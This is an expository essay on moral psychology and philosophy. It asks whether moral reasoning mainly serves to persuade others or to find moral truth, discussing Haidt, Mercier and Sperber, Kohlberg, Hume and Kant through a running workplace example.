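# Is moral reasoning mainly for persuading others or for finding moral truth?

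## The question and the terms it depends on

Moral reasoning is conscious, step-by-step thinking about what is right or wrong. Philosophers and psychologists have mostly seen it as the way people work out what they ought to do. A rival view, influential since the start of this century, is that people usually reach moral conclusions by intuition, then use reasoning to justify those conclusions and persuade others. This view has two main forms. *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail* (2001), by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, proposes that quick intuitions cause moral judgments and that reasoning mostly serves to influence other people. *Why do humans reason?* (2011), by the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, proposes more broadly that all reasoning evolved mainly for exchanging arguments. Rationalists reply that present or past reasoning often produces moral judgments and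 corrects them.

Suppose Tom and Mira spend a month writing a proposal together. At a department meeting, Tom presents it as "my proposal", and the head of department praises him for it. Ana, a colleague in the room, thinks Tom did wrong. Ben, another colleague there, disagrees because people talk loosely in meetings and everybody knows who works with whom.

Perhaps Ana heard the word "my" and felt at once that this was a shabby thing to do. That would be a moral intuition, a moral judgment that comes to mind quickly, without awareness of the steps that led to it.

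Or perhaps she noticed nothing at the time. That evening she opens an early draft, sees that Mira wrote more than half of it, remembers that Mira is up for promotion and that Tom knows this, and concludes that Tom wronged Mira. In this version the reasons came before the judgment, and she would not have made it without them.

Or suppose Ana had her flash of disapproval in the meeting and started to look for grounds only when Ben asked what was bothering her. She says Tom has hurt Mira's chances of promotion, but Ben points out that the committee made its decision last week. She then says what he did was bad for trust in the team, but Ben says the whole team, Mira included, was joking about it over lunch. Ana keeps her judgment and looks for another reason. This is post hoc reasoning, also called rationalization, which means reasoning to support a judgment one has already made.

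Ana may say the same words ("he hurt Mira's chances") whether that thought produced her judgment or she came up with it on the spot for Ben. To tell the two cases apart, we have to see whether her judgment changes when the reason no longer holds, because asking for her reasons would get the same answer in both.

A real moral judgment can involve both intuition and reasoning. Guglielmo (2015), in *Moral judgment as information processing*, reviewed the main psychological models and concluded that people usually notice quickly, by intuition, that something bad has happened. They then consider who caused it, whether that person meant it, and why. This can also be quick when the answers are plain, but people tend to deliberate when the information is ambiguous or conflicting. So Ana might get angry at once and still need an hour to decide whether Tom forgot Mira or left her out on purpose. Guglielmo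 also notes that a judgment that looks intuitive may be earlier conscious reasoning that has become automatic. If Ana thought hard about credit ten years ago, after somebody took hers, her quick reaction now may come from that reasoning.

### Reasoning, and reasoning badly

The answer can depend on how "reasoning" is defined. Haidt defines moral reasoning as conscious mental activity that transforms given information about people in order to reach a moral judgment. Taken strictly, that excludes Ana's search for grounds, since she had already reached her judgment, though Haidt plainly wants to count such searches as reasoning. Philosophers sometimes define reasoning more narrowly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003), a reasoner lets her assessment of her reasons guide her responsibly as she tries to reach a well-supported answer to a well-defined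 question. By that standard, Ana's performance in front of Ben is hardly reasoning, and the claim that moral reasoning is mostly rationalization is false by definition.

Mercier and Sperber offer a more neutral definition. They define inference as any production of new beliefs or other mental representations from old ones, most of which happens unconsciously. Reasoning is the special case in which a person is conscious of both a conclusion and its premises, and sees the premises as reasons to accept it. The most useful definition of moral reasoning stays close to theirs. It is conscious, step-by-step thinking about what is right or wrong, in which the thinker recognizes reasons for a conclusion as reasons. This covers both Ana reasoning alone with the draft and Ana reasoning when Ben presses her, and leaves open which is more typical.

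Haidt counts both intuition and reasoning as forms of cognition, and he warns against equating the distinction between them with feeling versus thinking. An intuition carries a feeling of approval or disapproval, but it can also depend on understanding, as Ana's flash of annoyance depended on her grasping who had written what. Intuition is quick and effortless, and only its result reaches awareness, while reasoning is slower, takes effort and has at least some conscious steps.

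Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by the conclusion one wants to reach. Ana might reason this way because she is fond of Mira or has disliked Tom for years. Haidt sorts the relevant motives into wishes to get on smoothly with other people and wishes to protect one's picture of oneself and the world. Myside bias is the tendency to find reasons for one's own view and neglect reasons against it. It doesn't require such a motive. Ana could have nothing at stake and still, having formed an opinion, think only of what supports it. The two are hard to distinguish in practice. The psychologist Ziva Kunda, whose review Haidt draws on, concluded that wanting a conclusion affects reasoning mainly by biasing what people search for in memory, so that they look only for supporting evidence. Haidt compares people who reason this way to a lawyer building a case rather than a judge searching for the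 truth.

### Three claims in one question

The question of whether moral reasoning is mainly for persuading others or for finding the truth mixes together three separate claims. The causal claim is that reasoning rarely produces a person's moral judgments. The functional claim is that reasoning evolved for persuasion or justification. The epistemic claim is that reasoning does not lead to moral truth. None of these claims entails either of the others, though they are easy to confuse.

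Even if the causal claim is true and Ana, like nearly everyone, judges by intuition nearly all the time, reasoning might have evolved for something unlike persuasion, such as planning a hunt. People might just seldom apply it to moral questions. On the rare occasions when Ana does reason about a moral question, she may well get the right answer.

Now suppose that only the functional claim is true, that is, people can reason because arguing well helped some of our ancestors do better. Ana gives Ben her argument, and he considers it, finds it good and changes his mind. Reasoning has then produced Ben's judgment, and if the argument was sound, the judgment is correct.

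The epistemic claim could hold on its own, because reasoning that evolved for solitary thought could still lead to false moral conclusions. For example, the members of a guild might think hard about every moral question, in private and with nobody to impress, but always start from the premise that an apprentice's work belongs to the master. They would conclude that a master who takes all the credit has done nothing wrong.

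Haidt calls his model anti-rationalist only in the limited sense that moral reasoning is rarely the direct cause of moral judgment. He says explicitly that the model describes how people judge and is not advice on how they should, so anyone who quotes him in support of trusting one's gut has misread him. He also cites work by the psychologist Jonathan Baron showing that people who follow their moral intuitions often bring about poor or disastrous results in public policy.

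Mercier and Sperber make the functional claim. They also write that skilled arguers "are not after the truth but after arguments supporting their views". This describes what arguers aim at, so it is not the epistemic claim, though it sounds like it. A person who only wants to win can still reach a true conclusion, particularly if her listener is hard to fool. Some philosophers do argue from the origins of moral thinking to doubts about its truth, using a debunking argument (an argument that a belief is unjustified because what caused it has no connection with its truth). Such arguments need extra premises, which are disputed.

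### What "mainly for" means

The functional claim uses "function" in the biological sense. A function of a trait is an effect that helped organisms with the trait and so explains why the trait evolved and persisted. The heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts.

A trait can have several functions. Mercier and Sperber give the example of human feet, which serve for both walking and running. Both uses may have helped our ancestors, but humans stand with the whole sole on the ground, which suits walking better than running. This is strong evidence that walking is the main function. "Mainly" here refers to how well a trait's structure suits a task. A sprinter who ran everywhere would still have feet built mainly for walking, and running would not be a misuse of them.

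The example rules out some bad arguments about reasoning on both sides. Ana's sincere wish to know the truth about Tom shows nothing about what the ability to reason evolved for, just as a runner's intentions show nothing about the anatomy of the heel. Counting how often people reason to persuade and how often they reason to find out doesn't help either. A case in which reasoning corrected somebody's mistaken intuition doesn't refute the claim about its function. Mercier and Sperber grant that this happens, but they doubt that such occasional benefits explain why humans devote resources to reasoning, or why they have the ability at all. On their account, evidence would be a feature of reasoning that makes sense if reasoning is for one job and looks like a defect if it is for another.

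The same question applies to moral judgment as distinct from moral reasoning. Haidt remarks that, from an evolutionary perspective, it would be strange if people's moral judgment served mainly for accuracy, regardless of the harm that comes from siding with enemies against friends. His point concerns Ana's flash of disapproval, and it could be right even if Mercier and Sperber were wrong about the reasoning that follows.

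### What moral truth might be

The meaning of the epistemic claim depends on what moral truth there is to find. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), moral realists hold that people who make moral claims purport to report facts, and that at least some of these claims are true. On this view, Ana can be right about Tom in much the same way that she can be right that the proposal is forty pages long. Many realists add that moral facts do not depend on what anyone thinks of them. For realists, reasoning finds moral truth if it tracks these facts.

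Constructivists hold that moral truths, so far as there are any, depend on what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions. Tom did wrong if, say, people would forbid what he did when choosing rules for shared work without knowing which partner they would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) sets out the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's contrast between this view and the realism she opposes. The realist thinks that some procedures for answering moral questions are correct because they track truths that exist independently, whereas Korsgaard thinks that moral questions have answers because there are correct procedures for reaching them. Constructivism therefore ties moral truth to reasoning much more closely than realism does, but only to reasoning done properly, and actual people may fall far short of that.

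Others deny that there is any moral truth, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* distinguishes two ways of doing so. For a non-cognitivist such as A. J. Ayer, someone who says that stealing money is wrong states nothing true or false; it is like saying "Stealing money!!" in a disapproving tone. An error theorist thinks that Ana does state something, but that nothing in the world makes it true, just as an atheist thinks about statements about God. If either view is right, the epistemic claim is true whatever psychologists find. Ana's reasoning could still show her that she had the facts wrong, or that she holds Tom to a standard she ignores in her own case.

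Moral realism doesn't establish that moral reasoning is mainly for finding truth. Even if there are objective moral facts, reasoning may not lead people to them. A person can consistently believe in such facts and also believe that nobody's moral judgments are ever justified.

### Hume, Kant and Kohlberg

The dispute about reason's role in moral judgment is much older than the experiments. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, called reason the "slave of the passions". He argued that reason can work out abstract relations between ideas and find causes and effects, but that neither can move anyone to act unless some passion is already present. Knowing that one thing causes another won't move a person who is indifferent to both. He said something similar about moral judgment. Ana can establish by reasoning that Mira wrote half the proposal, that Tom knew it, and that such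 behaviour harms a workplace over time, but she won't judge that he did wrong until those facts make her feel disapproval.

Haidt claims Hume as a predecessor, with some justification, but the causal claim is about what usually comes first, whereas Hume's thesis is about what a moral judgment requires. On the reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, the feelings that matter are those of someone who contemplates an action from an imaginatively sensitive and unbiased point of view, after reasoning about the facts. Even if Ana deliberated for a week, Hume would still trace her verdict to sentiment.

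Immanuel Kant gave reason a far larger role. He argued that the supreme principle of morality, the Categorical Imperative, is a principle of rationality that binds all rational agents whatever they desire. In its best-known form, it requires that the principle behind an action could be a law for everyone. Tom's principle might be "claim joint work as your own when it pays". If everybody followed it, nobody would believe a claim of authorship, so there would be nothing to gain by making one. Kant thought one must answer the basic questions of ethics without relying on observations of human behaviour because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* explains, these could show only what people actually do. An experiment in which everybody judged by gut feeling would therefore not refute his principle. It would count only against the claim that people ordinarily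 reach their judgments in Kant's way.

The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg thought that ordinary people reason their way to moral judgments and get better at it. The main schools of psychology before him had thought that reasoning did little to shape these judgments. Freud thought that unconscious motives drive people's judgments and that people then find acceptable reasons for them, and behaviourists explained morality by what a society rewards and punishes. Kohlberg began in the 1950s by interviewing 72 boys in Chicago, aged 10, 13 and 16. *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* (Crain, 1985) reproduces his best-known dilemma. A woman is dying of cancer, and a druggist has discovered a medicine that might save her. He pays $200 for the radium in it and charges $2,000 for a small dose. Her husband, Heinz, can raise only about half the price, and the druggist refuses to sell it for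 less or to wait for the rest. Heinz breaks into the store and steals the drug. Kohlberg asked whether he should have done that.

Kohlberg didn't much care whether a boy said yes or no. He scored the reasoning, which he sorted into six stages on three levels:

| Level | Stage | What the reasoning turns on | A typical thought about Heinz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preconventional | 1 | Obedience and punishment | Stealing is bad because you get punished |
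| Preconventional | 2 | Self-interest and fair exchange | He may steal it if he wants his wife to live |
| Conventional | 3 | Good motives and relationships | He was a good man for wanting to save her |
| Conventional | 4 | Keeping society in order | If everyone broke the law for a good reason, there would be chaos |
| Postconventional | 5 | Basic rights and a social contract | Her right to live outweighs the druggist's property |
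| Postconventional | 6 | Universal principles of justice | Even the druggist would agree, if he might find himself in her place |

A child at stage 1 and an adult at stage 4 may both condemn the theft because it is against the law, so Kohlberg insisted on asking people to explain their answers further. He and his colleagues could not find people who consistently reasoned at stage 6, and by the early 1980s he had dropped it from the scoring manual and called it a "theoretical stage".

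Kohlberg thought that people move up the stages through their own thinking, and that arguments with others very often prompt this thinking. Crain imagines a man who says that everyone must obey the law because society depends on it, and a woman who replies that Nazi Germany was well organised too. Working out how to answer her may move the man a little closer to stage 5. So argument between people is also important in Kohlberg's rationalist account, because it prompts a person to think better, and that thinking then shapes the judgment.

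Haidt doubts that the interviews can show this. A boy who immediately felt that Heinz did right will also give reasons when an interviewer asks for them, and will give more when a stranger keeps challenging him.

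## Haidt's view: reasoning defends intuitions to other people

Haidt thought other rationalist evidence was ambiguous in the same way as the interviews. The developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues had found that people who thought life begins at conception generally opposed abortion, while people who thought it begins later generally did not. They took this to show that beliefs about when life begins shape judgments about abortion. Haidt answered that the judgment could just as easily have produced the belief, since someone who recoils from abortion and then has to say why may well decide that life begins at conception.

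Haidt's social intuitionist model applies this reversal to moral judgment in general. He draws the model as a diagram of two people and six causal links.

### The six links

Say that Ana and Ben are old friends as well as colleagues, and that they come back to the subject of Tom over dinner.

Ana's sudden disapproval in the meeting is the first link, intuitive judgment. When Ben asks what is bothering her, she looks for reasons, which is the second link, post hoc reasoning.

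Ana then tells Ben that Mira worked on the budget until midnight three nights running, and that Tom stood there while the head of department thanked him for it. Haidt calls this the reasoned persuasion link. In his diagram, the arrow runs from Ana's reasoning to Ben's intuition, not to Ben's reasoning as one might expect. He proposes that such arguments persuade by triggering new feelings of approval or disapproval in the listener, not by being logically compelling. Ben pictures Mira alone in the office, feels sorry for her, and starts to disapprove of Tom too.

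Ben might have come to agree with Ana without hearing any of this, just because she is his friend and she is angry. Haidt calls this the social persuasion link. In his example, a friend tells you how a man called Robert mistreated her. You have little need to think hard about what good reasons Robert might have had, because people save effort by agreeing with people they like, as the psychologist Shelly Chaiken found. If Robert is your friend too, you will be inclined to agree with both of them, so you may have to start thinking.

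The remaining two links are private, and one of them is reasoned judgment. Suppose Ben goes home and reasons that joint work should always carry both names, that Tom knew this was joint work, and that Tom therefore did wrong, although Ben still feels no indignation. Haidt accepts that reasoning causes the judgment here, but he expects this mostly when the first intuition is weak and the person has mental capacity to spare. When the intuition is strong, he thinks it usually persists, so Ben would say that Tom did wrong while still feeling that Tom didn't.

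Or Ben might imagine being Mira in that meeting while somebody else gets the praise. He feels hurt, and this gives him a second intuition that conflicts with his first. This is the private reflection link. Ben can settle the conflict by going with the stronger feeling or by applying a principle to choose between the two.

Haidt treats four links (intuitive judgment, post hoc reasoning, reasoned persuasion and social persuasion) as the core of the model. He thinks private reasoning seldom overturns a judgment because people seldom use reasoning to question what they already believe. He makes an exception for philosophers, who are trained to follow arguments to unwelcome conclusions and whom the psychologist Deanna Kuhn found to be one of the few groups that reason well. When Haidt and the psychologist Fredrik Björklund restated the model in 2008, they expected private reasoning to matter "somewhat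 rarely outside of highly specialized subcultures" (quoted in Miller's 2009 review of *Moral Psychology, Volume 2*). This is a hypothesis, and Haidt's 2001 article contains no count of how often ordinary people change their minds on their own.

In Haidt's account, even private reflection tends to end in a feeling. Abortion may seem wrong to someone when she thinks about the fetus and right when she thinks about the pregnant woman. She goes back and forth, building a case for each side, and stops when one side feels right.

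### Four reasons to doubt that reasoning comes first

Haidt gives four reasons for thinking that reasoning rarely causes moral judgments. They are not equally strong.

People evaluate almost everything they perceive, and very quickly. In experiments that Haidt cites, a briefly shown word, face or photograph of an animal changed how quickly people evaluated whatever came next, so they must have evaluated the first item to some degree within a quarter of a second. People's impressions of a stranger after watching for five seconds are nearly the same as after watching for much longer. People also assume that good-looking strangers are kind. Haidt infers that moral judgment works the same way. The experiments make it very plausible that Ana could reach a verdict on Tom before she started to think about him. They are much weaker evidence about what happens to that verdict over the next hour or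 week, when a rationalist would expect reasoning to shape it.

Haidt argues that when people reason about something that matters to them, they behave like lawyers. They look mainly for support and tend to stop once they find some, even if it is poor, because they want a coherent conclusion that fits what they already think. He grants that people sometimes ask the right questions and reach the truth, but he says that in the experiments showing this they have nothing to defend. For example, they might be finding out whether someone they are about to meet is an extrovert. When a moral commitment is at stake, as in studies of how people read evidence on the death penalty, he finds mostly bias. On his account, objective moral reasoning requires time, mental capacity, a wish to be accurate, no earlier judgment to justify and no social or personal motive that favours one answer. Gossip and quarrels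 never meet these conditions. An interview about an imaginary man and an imaginary druggist might, which would make the rationalists' favourite method a poor guide to moral judgment elsewhere.

People are also bad at knowing why they did something, and don't notice this. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Stanley Schachter asked people to take electric shocks, and gave some of them a dummy pill, telling them it would cause the same symptoms as a shock. Those people apparently blamed the pill for their pounding hearts, and they tolerated four times as much shock as the others. Only a quarter of them said they had blamed the pill. The rest made up other explanations, such as one man who thought he had got used to shocks by building radios as a boy.

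Haidt thinks moral explanations arise in the same way. Every culture has accepted reasons for praise and blame, such as "unprovoked harm is bad", and people who have to justify a judgment pick one that fits. He interprets Kohlberg's stages as a record of which reasons people can offer at each age. A young child may say that hitting is wrong because you get punished for it. But Turiel and others found that young children also think hitting is wrong when nobody punishes it, and even when an adult orders it. So the child can't be judging by whether hitting gets punished, and Haidt suspects the child is repeating something adults say.

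This is the best of the four arguments, because it shows a moral judgment that doesn't depend on the reason given for it. The shock experiment is weaker evidence because its participants were wrong about an influence that the experimenters had hidden from them. It doesn't follow that Ana is wrong when she says reading the early draft changed her mind about Tom.

Haidt's last reason is that moral behaviour seems to depend more on feeling than on reasoning. A large review by the psychologist Augusto Blasi had found that people who score higher on tests of moral reasoning behave somewhat better. Haidt suggests that both may come from intelligence and self-control, since moral reasoning scores correlate with IQ at 0.2 to 0.5, and their link with behaviour looks weak and inconsistent once IQ is controlled for. Two studies found that people with outstanding records of helping others reasoned no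 better, on Kohlberg's kind of test, than people without such records. Psychopaths understand the rules and know what their actions do to other people, but don't care. The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the bridge of the nose. They could still solve hypothetical moral dilemmas, but they showed no bodily reaction to pictures of mutilation or of people dying, and their decisions in real life were disastrous.

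This evidence supports the claim that emotion moves people to act, but the question was what makes them judge. Damasio's patients could tell right from wrong in the dilemmas he gave them, which if anything counts against the view that every moral judgment needs a gut feeling at the time. The point about IQ is also weaker than it looks, because IQ tests partly measure reasoning ability. Controlling for IQ may therefore remove part of the effect that a rationalist is looking for.

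### Disputes between people with strong intuitions

If Haidt is right, moral arguments go badly because both sides wrongly believe that their reasoning produces their judgments. He calls this belief the wag-the-dog illusion, with judgment as the dog and reasoning as its tail. People can easily make the same mistake about their opponents and expect that refuting an opponent's reasons will change his mind. Haidt compares this to wagging a dog's tail by hand to make the dog happy. When neither side gives way, each decides that the other is stupid or dishonest.

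How a dispute turns out should therefore depend on how strongly each person felt at the start. If Ana is furious and Ben only thinks that people talk loosely in meetings, their views will probably end up closer, and their friendship will push them that way whatever they say. If both have strong, opposite intuitions, as in most debates about abortion, Haidt expects reasons to have very little effect. Reasons may even make things worse, since each side's arguments prompt the other to think up more.

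Haidt thinks one person can still change another's mind by getting her to see the matter differently, and that this works best before a conflict has begun. His example is Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech, which relied on metaphors and images more than on logic to make white Americans feel that segregation was unjust. Metaphors can also carry an argument. Comparing Saddam Hussein to Hitler implies that somebody has to stop him, while comparing Iraq to Vietnam implies that the United States should keep out. Haidt says that such arguments are a form of reasoning, though one designed to trigger intuitions.

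Haidt thinks a listener's openness to an argument depends heavily on who is making it. In *The Righteous Mind*, his 2012 book for general readers, he compares intuition to an elephant and reasoning to its rider. City Ethics, an organisation concerned with ethics in local government, quotes a passage in which he says that when people feel affection or admiration for a speaker, or want to please her, the elephant leans towards her and the rider tries to find the truth in her arguments. City Ethics concludes that advice will make little difference to officials who don't want to please the adviser, and that the people they do want to please are often too much like them to say anything useful.

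### Reasoning as a press secretary

In 2001 Haidt compared the moral reasoner to a lawyer. By 2005, when the philosopher Tamler Sommers interviewed him, he was comparing reason to a press secretary who works for the emotions, and the 2012 book builds on this image. A president's press secretary has to defend every policy to reporters but can't change any of them. If a reporter points out that today's policy contradicts last week's, the secretary can try to reconcile the two but can't agree that the policy needs rethinking.

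In *The Righteous Mind*, Haidt (2012) also explains why people would have evolved to reason like this, beginning with a thought experiment. The gods toss a coin when you are born. If it lands heads, you will be scrupulously honest all your life, but everybody will take you for a scoundrel. If it lands tails, you will lie and cheat whenever it suits you, but everybody will think you a model of virtue. Plato's *Republic* argues at length for choosing heads. In it, Plato's brother Glaucon challenges Socrates to show that justice itself, and not just a reputation for it, makes people happy. Minozzi and Neblo (2015), political scientists and critics of Haidt, note that he calls Glaucon "the guy who got it right".

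Haidt means that Glaucon described people accurately, not that they should choose tails. He thinks that our ancestors depended on what others thought of them, so looking good mattered more than discovering the truth. Much of the background is already in the 2001 article. Chimpanzees mostly punish only those who have harmed them, whereas humans constantly discuss and punish wrongs done to other people. Ana lost nothing when Tom took the credit, but she condemns him anyway. A person whose reputation depends on bystanders like her benefits from being able to explain himself. Haidt supports his view with research on self-esteem and with the psychologist Philip Tetlock's experiments on people who expect to have to justify their decisions. In a passage quoted in Mockingbird's *Surviving November Pt 2* (2012), he says that moral thinking resembles a politician's search for votes more than a scientist's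 search for truth. He adds, following Tetlock, that people are also trying to convince themselves.

Haidt was also enthusiastic about Mercier and Sperber's theory that reasoning evolved for argument. The introduction to Mercier's *The Argumentative Theory* (2011) quotes him as saying that evolution designed reasoning "to help us win arguments" and not to pursue the truth. He added that people find it hard to see the flaws in their own reasoning and that other people are there to find them. This makes him less gloomy about reasoning than his comparison of it to a press secretary suggests, since facing good critics may improve a person's view.

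The argument from reputation works only if the audience can't tell looking right from being right. If Ben is good at spotting a feeble excuse, Tom's surest way to keep Ben's good opinion is to have behaved decently or to have a sound reason for what he did. Minozzi and Neblo make the related objection that Haidt assumes reasoning must always serve its original purpose. They argue that people also feel accountable to good reasoning itself, and someone who feels this will be uncomfortable with a bad argument even when it persuades others.

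### What Haidt does not claim

Haidt said that his model describes how people judge, not how they should. In 2001 he presented it as a plausible alternative to rationalism, "not as an established fact". Most of his evidence came from research on attitudes, first impressions, persuasion and the explanation of behaviour. He wrote that researchers had established each of the four core links in some area of judgment, though not necessarily in moral judgment. So his case rested largely on an analogy between moral judgment and other kinds of judgment, which is a reasonable start but leaves most of the testing to do.

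Haidt suggested testing this view by giving people a distracting task. If reasoning mostly follows judgment, the task should worsen the reasons people give but not their judgments, whereas a rationalist should expect the judgments to suffer too. He also predicted that moral reasoning would look more post hoc in more natural settings, where participants discuss real stories about people they know in ordinary conversation with others.

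Haidt has objected several times to the charge that he leaves reasoning out. Four of the six links in his model involve reasoning, and three of those can change a judgment: Ana's arguments can change Ben's mind, and Ben can change it himself by reasoning or by reflection. When two critics claimed that the model had no role for reasoning, Haidt (2004) replied in *The emotional dog gets mistaken for a possum* that they had attacked a stripped-down model that was not his. In *Moral Psychology*, a summary of his research, he says that moral reasoning does affect judgment, but mainly between people, "as they talk, gossip, and argue". He has not given reasoning a much larger role than that. When the psychologist Darcia Narvaez proposed that intuition and reasoning are equal partners, Haidt (2010) answered in *Moral Psychology Must Not Be Based on Faith and Hope* that the partnership is "far from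 equal".

### Triggering an intuition and seeing a reason

Haidt and Björklund wrote in 2008 that the reasons people give each other "are best seen as attempts to trigger the right intuitions in others". "Right" could mean either the intuitions the speaker wants the listener to have or the ones that are correct for the case.

The philosopher Daniel Jacobson objected, as Miller reports, that Haidt and Björklund seem to equate giving somebody a reason with persuading them. If they do, they can't distinguish between telling Ben that Mira wrote more than half of the proposal and showing him a photograph in which Tom looks smug, since either might trigger disapproval. One of Haidt's own experiments illustrates the problem. He and the psychologist Thalia Wheatley hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a particular word, "take" for some and "often" for others. When the word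 appeared in a story about somebody's behaviour, it triggered an intuition and they condemned the behaviour more harshly, although the word was no reason to condemn anybody. The philosopher Michael Lynch (2012) argues similarly in *A Vote for Reason* that in ordinary disagreements we want our reasons to convince our opponents and don't want to manipulate them.

In *Social intuitionists reason, in conversation* (2008), Haidt and Björklund replied to their commentators that reasoning does have a place in their model, in the exchange between people. They also made a concession to Narvaez, who had listed twelve moments from her own life in which she deliberated consciously about what to do, such as how to tell her boss that the workload was unfair. They accepted these as familiar and limited the model to judgments about other people, leaving out decisions about one's own conduct. Miller thinks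 this doesn't help, because each of Narvaez's questions has a counterpart about somebody else that may need just as much thought, such as whether a colleague told her boss in the best way. The concession also doesn't answer Jacobson's objection, because when Ana gives Ben reasons to think badly of Tom, she is judging another person, which the narrower model still covers.

A better defence is that having the right intuition and seeing a good reason may be the same event. When Ben hears how much of the proposal Mira wrote and immediately thinks worse of Tom, his reaction is an intuition by Haidt's definition, but he is also responding to the fact that makes Tom's behaviour wrong, if it was wrong. *Reason with me* summarises similar replies from Haidt's critics, who say that an intuition can depend on reasons the person isn't conscious of, and that people who can't state their reasons may still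 be responding to them.

We can tell Ben apart from the hypnotised readers by the same test we used for Ana's reasons, which is whether his judgment changes when the reason no longer holds. Suppose he learns that Mira had asked Tom to present the work as his own because she wanted to stay out of a departmental feud. If his disapproval fades, Ana's argument had given him a reason; otherwise, it had only triggered an intuition. Haidt can't easily reject this test, since he lists a judgment's failure to respond to large changes in the facts as a sign of post hoc reasoning. But if he accepts it, he has to give up the contrast between persuading people by good arguments and persuading them by triggering intuitions, because a good argument may do both. His disagreement with the rationalists would then be about how often people's intuitions pass the test.

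## Mercier and Sperber's view: reasoning evolved for exchanging arguments

Haidt explains why Ana gives Ben reasons, but he says less about why Ben should listen. If Ana picked her reasons to fit a verdict she had already reached, Ben might do better to ignore them. Mercier and Sperber begin with this problem for the listener and argue that people evolved the ability to reason because reasoning helped solve it.

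### Why speakers need arguments

Communication lasts only if both sides benefit. If the messages people received mostly harmed them, they would stop paying attention, and then nobody would gain by sending any. This could happen because speakers can often gain by misleading their listeners. A few signals are hard to fake. A sickly deer can't grow large antlers, and nobody can falsely say "I am not mute" aloud. But people can lie about most things, such as whether a river is safe to cross or whether Tom steals credit.

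Mercier and Sperber infer that listeners need abilities to guard against false or misleading information, which they call epistemic vigilance. People mainly check whether the speaker is knowledgeable and means well, which children begin to do at about age three, and whether the message fits what they already believe. If it doesn't fit, they can reject the message or, if they trust the speaker enough, revise their beliefs.

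These checks keep out some true messages as well as false ones. In an example from a 2016 review by Mercier, Sarah plans to take line A of the subway, and Martin tells her to take line B. If he says nothing more, she may well ignore him and be late. He could try to make her trust him more, perhaps by mentioning that he works for the subway. Or he could tell her that line A wasn't running this morning, so that she can see for herself why she should take line B.

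A speaker who argues starts from premises that the listener already believes or will accept on trust, and shows her that accepting the conclusion makes more sense than rejecting it. Mercier and Sperber point out in *Replies to Critics* (2019) that a mathematical proof from a scoundrel convinces a competent audience as well as one from an honest person. Few everyday arguments depend so little on their source. Sarah still has to trust Martin about this morning's trains, and Ben has to trust Ana that Mira wrote more than half of the proposal, unless he opens the draft. But trusting someone on a small point that one could check is easier than trusting her whole verdict.

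Speakers who can argue get more of their messages across, and listeners who can judge arguments learn things they would otherwise have refused to believe. Mercier and Sperber claim that these benefits are the main reason humans reason. Sperber and Mercier (2012), in *Reasoning as a social competence*, call the benefits to individual thinkers side effects. Most psychologists had assumed that people reason mainly to correct their own mistaken intuitions. Mercier and Sperber reply that reasoning also introduces mistakes, and that people who reason about their own intuitions tend to defend them.

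They also hold the unusual view that reasoning itself depends on intuitions, which are about whether one thing is a reason for another. When Ben hears an argument, he simply sees whether the conclusion follows, and he is no more aware of how he sees this than of how he recognises a face. Most people find "I think, therefore I am" convincing at once, although philosophers still dispute whether it is a good argument and why. This view helps with Haidt's difficulty over persuasion. The people he hypnotised had an intuition that somebody had behaved badly. When Ben hears how much Mira wrote, he can also have an intuition that her share of the work is a reason to think somebody behaved badly.

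### Biased speakers and demanding listeners

If people evolved to reason in order to exchange arguments, they should reason differently as speakers and as listeners. Ana won't persuade Ben by listing excuses for Tom, so Mercier and Sperber expect her to think mostly of reasons on her own side. They regard this tendency, called myside bias, as a useful feature of how people produce arguments, though other psychologists had considered it a defect.

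They also expect speakers to be lazy. Suppose Sarah and Martin are choosing an apartment, and Martin prefers the one in Brooklyn because it would shorten his commute. Sarah could object that her own would get longer, that she has had the longer commute for years, or that she would have to travel at rush hour. Martin could prepare an answer to every possible objection, but it takes less effort to wait and see which ones she raises. Similarly, Ana first told Ben that Tom had hurt Mira's chances of promotion, and brought up trust in the team only after Ben answered.

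Listeners should be demanding, because a listener who accepts bad arguments is easy to mislead. They should also be objective enough to accept a good argument for a conclusion they dislike or from a person they distrust, since otherwise they would gain little from hearing arguments.

On this view, people should reason worst when they are alone and already have an opinion, because nobody is there to demand better arguments. They will pile up weak arguments for their opinion and may become more sure of it. When they have no strong opinion, they should tend to choose whatever is easiest to justify. For example, shoppers often choose a gadget with features they don't need because they find it hard to justify buying a simpler one at the same price, and then they enjoy it less.

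Mercier and Sperber have said it would count against their view if people were deeply biased against good reasons that challenge their beliefs. It would also count against their view if myside bias ran through all human thinking and not just reasoning, because the bias would then need some other explanation.

Mercier and Sperber added a second function, justification, in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017). In *Précis of The Enigma of Reason* (2019), they note that humans cooperate with people outside their families far more than other primates do. To cooperate safely, people have to judge who would make a competent and fair partner. They see only a little of how others behave, so they rely heavily on gossip, and anyone with a bad reputation loses opportunities. People therefore have a strong incentive to explain their own actions and an incentive to check other people's explanations. As with argument,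 Mercier and Sperber expect speakers to be biased and listeners to be critical.

### What Ben can learn from a biased speaker

A small calculation shows that Ben can learn even from a speaker who looks only for reasons on her own side.

Suppose Ben gives Ana's view of Tom a 0.3 chance of being right. He knows she will argue for it either way. But he also knows people can find an argument as good as hers with probability 0.8 when their view is right and 0.3 when it is wrong. Out of 100 such views, 30 are right, and their defenders find an argument this good for 24 of them. The other 70 are wrong, and their defenders find one for 21. So 24 of the 45 views with such an argument are right, and Ben's belief should rise to about 0.53. If Ana had tried and found nothing as good, his belief should have fallen to 6/55, or about 0.11.

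Now suppose that people can find an argument this good with probability 0.8 whether they are right or wrong. They find one for 24 of the 30 right views and 56 of the 70 wrong ones. Of those 80 views, 24 are right, so Ben's belief should stay at 0.3. But he may still think that wrong views seldom have such good arguments, in which case he will raise his belief to 0.53.

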